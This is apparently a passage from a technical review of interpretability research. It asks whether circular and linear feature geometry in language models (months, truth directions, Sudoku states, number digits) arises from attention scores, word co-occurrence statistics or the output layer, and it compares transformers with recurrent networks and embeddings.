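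Because the attention weights were frozen, the experiment does not measure what query-key scores would have added. These scores seem unnecessary for simple sentiment tasks, at least. Dong and colleagues found that MixiT classified 92.6% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 90.6% for the standard transformer. The role of MLP layers is less clear, because Tigges and colleagues concentrated on attention heads. The output-layer account also applies here, because the choice between next tokens such as "great" and "terrible" often depends on sentiment.

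### Truth

A linear direction for truth can arise without query-key scores. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that spreads its attention evenly and learns only a value matrix. Each training text contains two subject-attribute pairs, such as a capital and its country, with a different subject in each. The attributes are either both correct or both random, so detecting whether the first is true helps the model predict the second.

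The value matrix learns to add the attribute associated with a subject and subtract the attribute stated. The two cancel in a true statement but leave a remainder in a false one. Suppose a true statement ends up at (1, 0), and two false ones at (1, 1.73) and (1, −1.73). No weighted sum of the coordinates can separate the true statement from both false ones, because it lies midway between them. Layer normalisation scales all three to length 1, giving (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), so the first coordinate now separates true from false.

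Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their model the truth of the first statement is linearly separable at its attribute only with the normalisation step. The same rescaling also improves the model's performance by making its next prediction more confident after a true statement. The direction is therefore a by-product of a change in vector length and arises without pressure from any reader. The researchers regard this as one possible mechanism and probably not the only one.

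Attention scores can still determine whether the code forms. When Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the query and key matrices, using only true statements, the model learned to attend only to the current token. It then no longer combined the expected and actual attributes, and it couldn't handle false statements.

In large models, truthfulness is also linearly separable in the queries used to compute attention scores. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) tested truthfulness and three other concepts, including power-seeking, in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Linear classifiers separated examples of each concept from counterexamples in many heads' queries and values, and they succeeded in a larger share of query and value spaces than of head outputs. Queries are a linear function of the normalised residual stream, so the concepts must be linearly separable in that stream too. But a concept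 in a head's queries affects the head's scores only if some of its keys respond to that concept.

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) made models more truthful by adding a vector to the attention heads' queries. Removing the main directions of key variation from this vector eliminated most of the gain, even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the keys' variance. Changes in attention scores can therefore affect truthfulness. But a vector added to queries can act only through those scores, so the result doesn't show how much they contribute when nobody intervenes.

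An intervention on the residual stream can act through any later component that reads from it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that the effect of a direction that controls refusal fell by about 9% when attention scores were held fixed, by 64% when the value path was held fixed, and by 45% when the direction's direct effect on MLP layers was removed.

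### Board states

When researchers changed the Othello model's linear board state, its predicted moves changed too. This shows that the model uses the state, but not which component reads it.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) examines an eight-layer transformer that solves 97.5% of Sudoku puzzles. Linear probes in the middle layers detected with perfect accuracy whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box. Probes for the digit in a single cell reached only about 80% accuracy. The features that Sudoku's rules depend on were therefore easier to read linearly than the contents of individual cells.

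Several middle-layer heads attend mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes. Their value paths lower the scores of digits already there and raise the scores of missing ones. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of one such head with its average, the scores of illegal placements in its part of the board rose by 0.9 to 1.7.

In the last MLP layer, 91 neurons each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. On boards with two such cells, switching off the neurons for a cell reduced the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 on average. The unembedding vectors also reflect shared rows, columns, boxes and digits.

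The value path, the MLP neurons and the unembedding therefore all have a known role in this model. The heads must also select the right cells, but Kniazev and Fijalkow did not work out how the query-key scores select them. To attend to a particular row, a head needs the location of each placement, which is a different feature from the presence of a digit.

### Changing the form of the score

A direct test of the query-key account would change how attention computes its scores and keep the other linear readers the same. Hindupur and colleagues came closest when they replaced dot products with distances in their small model, but that change only added a penalty for long vectors, so it does not show what happens without bilinearity.

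A stronger version would pass the query and key together through a small neural network to produce the score, which could then single out the middle of three counts even if they lay on a straight line. If the count curve bends because attention has to select by dot product, it should be straighter in this model. If it bends because the residual stream has limited room, or because of how earlier layers add up the count, changing the score should make little difference.

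## Would the same shapes arise from text statistics or without attention?

Even if the form of the score were changed, the text itself could still produce these shapes. Writers mention January near February more often than near July, and they tend to mention nearby years and nearby places together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that this regularity alone produces circles and smooth curves in word-embedding models. These models have no attention and learn one fixed vector for each word from counts of which words appear near each other.

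### Twelve months on a circle

Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. Karkada and colleagues compare P_ij with the value expected by chance:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry of M is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for two words that appear together three times as often. Earlier work had shown that training word2vec, a standard embedding model, makes the dot product of two word vectors roughly equal to their entry in M. A model with d coordinates keeps the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern over words that M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector becomes one coordinate, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

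Now suppose the entry for months m and n depends only on the number of months between them, counted the short way round the year, so that M_mn = C(m − n). Each row of the table is then the row above moved along by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Multiplying it by a wave that completes k cycles a year gives the same wave back:

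$$\sum_n C(m-n)\cos(30^\circ k n) = \lambda_k \cos(30^\circ k m), \qquad \lambda_k=\sum_d C(d)\cos(30^\circ k d)$$

We can check this by writing n as m − d and expanding the cosine of the difference. The sine terms cancel because C is the same for d months forward and d months back. A sine wave gives the same λ_k, so for k from 1 to 5 there are two equally strong patterns, a cosine and a sine. Together they place month m at the angle 30° · k · m on a circle.

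For example, let C halve with each month of separation, from 1 for a month with itself to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The eigenvalues for k = 1, 2 and 3 are then 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61, and their circles have radii of 0.57, 0.41 and 0.32. The largest eigenvalue, 2.95, belongs to k = 0, but its pattern adds the same number to every month, so subtracting the average removes it. A plot of the two strongest remaining directions therefore shows the twelve months in order on a circle. Adding a third direction, which rises and falls twice a year, bends the circle into a saddle.

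The symmetry guarantees only that the coordinates are waves. The months appear in calendar order only if the slowest wave is also the strongest, which depends on C. In Wikipedia, C falls off roughly exponentially with distance, which favours slow waves.

The assumption holds well but not perfectly for real months. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured M in 17 million words of Wikipedia, after separating the month "May" from the verb. A single value for each interval predicted the individual entries of M with an R² of 0.87. In the two strongest planes, neighbouring months were typically 31° and 66° apart, close to the predicted 30° and 60°.

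Years don't wrap around, so their curve stays open and its waves need not complete a whole number of cycles over the range. Karkada and colleagues derive this curve for an exponential C and find it in Wikipedia embeddings, with kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. They also prove that a linear probe can read the value from such a curve, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight ramp, and each added wave reduces the error. A quantity can therefore become linearly decodable even when training doesn't reward this.

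The vectors for months and years in Gemma 2 2B, a transformer, have similar shapes, and its vectors for US states vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. The theory predicts the relative strengths of the waves better than their absolute sizes, because the real matrix also has negative eigenvalues, which the simplest version of the proof excludes.

### Taking away the months' own statistics

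If the circle came only from how often months appear together, removing those counts should destroy it. In their abstract, Karkada and colleagues describe removing every sentence that contains two months. In the experiment, they instead set every month-month entry in the co-occurrence matrix to the value expected by chance. This is a milder change than deleting sentences, which would also remove some pairings of months with other words.

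The months still formed a circle in the right order, even though the researchers left "May" out when they chose the directions to plot. The dot products between the month vectors closely matched the month-month entries the researchers had erased.

The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. If thousands of words vary with the season, the yearly wave is a pattern across all of them, and its eigenvalue grows with the number of such words. The edit changed only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. With as many coordinates as words, the vectors could have reproduced the erased entries exactly, but this model had 1,000 coordinates for 25,000 words, so it had to reuse the shared pattern. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but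 the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the proof from shifts to any group of symmetries, such as reflections or rotations. If the symmetries leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the coordinates of the word vectors split into blocks. Each symmetry mixes coordinates only within a block, and no block can be split into smaller ones with this property. For shifts around a cycle, the blocks are the cosine and sine pairs.

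The 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales show why the function C matters. Their co-occurrence table stays mostly the same (R² = 0.82) when all chords move up by the same interval, or when a reflection exchanges major and minor. The strongest wave turns by 150° per semitone, so chords seven semitones (a fifth) apart are only 30° apart, which produces the circle of fifths from music theory. A small transformer trained on chord sequences learns the same circle.

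For stars and constellations, the relevant moves are rotations of the sky. The theory predicts a sphere, followed by weaker and finer patterns, and Storan and colleagues found this sequence in five of seven large language models. In Mistral Large 2, the positions on the sphere matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.92. Embeddings from four stargazing guides reached 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the labels were shuffled. However, the researchers had selected these guides because their word counts correlated with positions in the sky, and they found no such correlation in a Wikipedia sample 130 times as large. The guides show that some text carries this structure, but not how much of a model's training text does.

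### The same equation in the data and in the score

The word vectors of the months approximately satisfy w_i · w_j = C(i − j). This has the same form as q(i) · k(j) = f(i − j), the starting assumption of the theorem on shift-invariant scores, so both equations lead to waves. Word-embedding models have no attention, but they also use their vectors through dot products.

The same shapes can also arise from the output layer. Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, consider prompts such as "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" and suppose that replacing Monday with Tuesday shifts all the answer probabilities forward by one day. They let the last-layer vectors and the unembedding vectors take any values within a limit on their total squared length. They prove that the best output scores then depend only on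 the difference between the day in the prompt and the day in the answer. The dot product of two last-layer vectors, or of two unembedding vectors, likewise depends only on the difference between their days.

The length limit matters because output probabilities alone can't distinguish a circle from an ellipse. If the possible answers are interchangeable, as when different people name a favourite colour, the best unembedding vectors are all equally far apart. A head needs the same layout when it scores all mismatched categories alike. Du and colleagues found approximate versions of both patterns in a Mistral model.

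| Account | What depends only on the difference between two values | Which vectors it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | How often two words appear near each other | Word embeddings |
| Output layer | The probability of one word after a prompt containing the other | Last-layer and unembedding vectors |
| Query-key scores | A head's score for one token from another | The part of the residual stream that the head reads |

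A circle of months in a trained model is therefore not evidence for any one of these accounts over the others, and all of them may be true at once. For example, if text statistics have already put the months on a circle, an attention head can use that circle.

The accounts differ in what else they predict. Because researchers can measure C in a body of text, the statistical account gives the relative sizes of the circles, and it applies to words that no head compares. The query-key theorem doesn't give the sizes, but it does require a head's matrix W_Q^T W_K to slide the curve along itself, and word counts have no bearing on this property of the weights.

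### Features that no word stands for

Character counts and GPT-2's position vectors both form smooth curves. But no token means "the 42nd character of this line" or "the 500th token of this text", so a co-occurrence table has no rows for these values, and Karkada and colleagues' proof does not cover them.

Character counts may have a broader statistical explanation. The chance that a line break comes next depends roughly on the line's width minus the count, so the prediction targets are close to shift-invariant. Du and colleagues' theorem would need to be extended to quantities that don't wrap around, and to the early layers where the count curve appears, to apply here. The packing model is another possible explanation.

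Token position is harder to explain this way. A token's place in the training window does little to predict the next word, and attention is the main part of GPT-2 that uses the position vectors. Song and Zhong attributed the smoothness of these vectors to the nature of language, which could be true even if the smoothness comes from attention. Words depend most on nearby words, so training favors heads that attend to nearby tokens. Language statistics would then shape the position vectors through the attention score.

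Context can also change a word's place on a curve. In word embeddings, "May" lies away from the other months because it is also a verb. When a prompt to Gemma 2 2B makes clear that it means the month, the arrangement of the twelve months becomes more circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this. Only attention can bring in information from the surrounding words, but the improvement might also depend on what the MLP layers do with that information.

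In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested how well fixed word statistics predict representations inside a transformer. For each pair of vocabulary items, they measured a head's average attention from one to the other. They used these averages, the input embeddings and the model's own MLP layers to predict how each token's average vector changes through the layers in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. Predictions based on co-occurrence were worse. The averages come from trained query-key scores, so attention changes the geometry in ways that word counts don't capture, but this doesn't establish that attention creates any particular curve.

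Early in training, the same averages could replace the actual attention in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters without increasing error. The averages and the actual attention began to diverge around the time the models learned to continue repeated sequences from their context. Fixed statistics may therefore determine the first layout of many words, before what heads do depends much on the particular text.

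### Networks without query-key scores

Linear structure in language models is older than the transformer. The analogy between king and queen came from a recurrent network in 2013, which reads one token at a time and updates a running vector. Such analogies held less consistently than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe embeddings, which come from co-occurrence counts, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

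Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained several kinds of model on the same 10 billion tokens and examined their vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. All the vectors contained patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so did a list of how often each number occurs in the text. But a linear probe could read a number's last digit from only some models' vectors. The scores below run from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), and the ranges cover two training algorithms.

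| Model | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 72–85 |
| Mamba-2 | 77–80 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 70–78 |
| word2vec | 29 |
| LSTM | about 0 |

A periodic pattern doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the last digit. Suppose a model stores each number as its last digit plus the number formed by its other digits. The average position still rises with the last digit and starts again every ten numbers, which creates the periodic pattern. But 13 (3 + 1) and 4 (4 + 0) are both stored as 4, so no probe can tell them apart.

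When Fu and colleagues swapped numbers between passages of the training text, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, so much of the structure depends on which words surround a number. They also trained on sequences containing at most one number, so a head could never match two numbers with each other. The last-digit score was still 45, and the score for telling odd from even was 86. With up to eight numbers per sequence, the last-digit score rose to 77. Query-key matching between numbers may contribute to that increase, but it can't have produced the structure found with at most one number per sequence.

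Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, recurrent networks often presented as alternatives to attention, are not a clean test of whether the shapes arise without it, because both keep a running summary of keys and values and read it with a query. A bilinear product still determines how much an earlier token contributes, but without a softmax. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, has no such product. Its vectors began to encode the last digit linearly once Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add its output to its input. This feature therefore does not require query-key scores, though a residual stream seems to help.

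Small recurrent networks can also separate independent features. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compares architectures on synthetic sequences produced by five independent hidden processes and reports that simple recurrent networks with 32 coordinates closely matched the transformers. Linear regression recovered all five processes, and about ten components held 95% of the variance, whereas a code for every combination would have needed 136 components. LSTMs also encoded the five processes, but less compactly.

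Comparisons based on sparse autoencoders reveal less about layout, because this method describes every vector as a sum of directions. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found that most features in Mamba, a predecessor of Mamba-2, resemble features in transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder, 2026) reports that 99.98% of the features in a small Mamba model have a strong match in a small Pythia model. However, the two features in the best-matched pair were both active on only 41% of the tokens where at least one was active. The researchers also chose the threshold for a strong match after seeing the results, and did not use random pairs as a baseline.

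One recurrent network, the GRU, does learn a clearly non-linear code. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and marked its position by scaling the vector. Suppose a is (1, 0), b is (0, 1), and the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, b is then stored as (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0, 0.01) = (1, 0.11). The network outputs a, the largest component, and receives it as its next input. It can then subtract (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.11) and makes b the largest component.

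In networks with 64 coordinates, edits based on this layered code changed the intended symbol 87% of the time, while edits based on a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked. Neither linear probes nor ordinary neural-network probes could recover the whole sequence at once. Networks with 512 or more coordinates stored each position in its own subspace, and so did small networks whose outputs were never fed back to them.

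These GRUs have a linear output layer, so having one does not force a network to store everything before it in a linear code. Peeling off one symbol at a time works for repeating a sequence in order, but an attention head often has to find one item directly, and Csordás and colleagues note that the layered code can't support that. This contrast fits the idea that how a network retrieves information shapes how it stores it, though they did not test transformers.

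### Exact solutions for how directions form

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, July 2026) presents a theory of learning in which concept directions arise without attention or word statistics. Its examples combine two binary concepts, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The difference between the representations of a red square and a red circle gives one direction for shape, and the blue examples give another. The cosine between these two directions, α, is 1 if shape has the same direction for both colours.

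Only an interaction between the concepts can lower α. This is the exclusive-or component, which groups red squares with blue circles. Let ν be its strength divided by the strength of shape, with ν_x for the inputs and ν_y for the targets. After training, a network with one hidden layer reaches

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If ν_x is 1, the inputs have no common direction for shape, but with ν_y = 0.04 the network still reaches α = 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, or 0.86 with four hidden layers. If either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction, α becomes 1. If ν_x · ν_y is below 1 and α starts below its final value, a network with very small initial weights first comes close to α = 1 and can stay there for a long time before α falls to its final value.

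The exact solution assumes that the network is linear and minimises squared error, and that its output layer always has the best weights for the current hidden layer. It also assumes that swapping squares with circles, or red with blue, leaves the pattern of similarities between examples unchanged. Under these assumptions, shape, colour and their interaction grow independently, each by its own equation. A common direction also requires the interaction to be weak enough in the inputs, the targets or both.

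Of the theory's assumptions, linearity matters most for real networks. With the ReLU activation, even perfectly clean targets guarantee α = 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than shape. Yang and colleagues also prove that ReLU weakens the alignment between a layer's weighted sums and its outputs. Consistent with this, removing the activation function from one MLP layer of Gemma 4 E2B improved the alignment for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, including the step from English to Spanish, measured on word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Their theory accounts for directions without query-key scores, but because it covers only yes-or-no concepts, it can't predict when an ordered quantity, such as a count, will form a curve.
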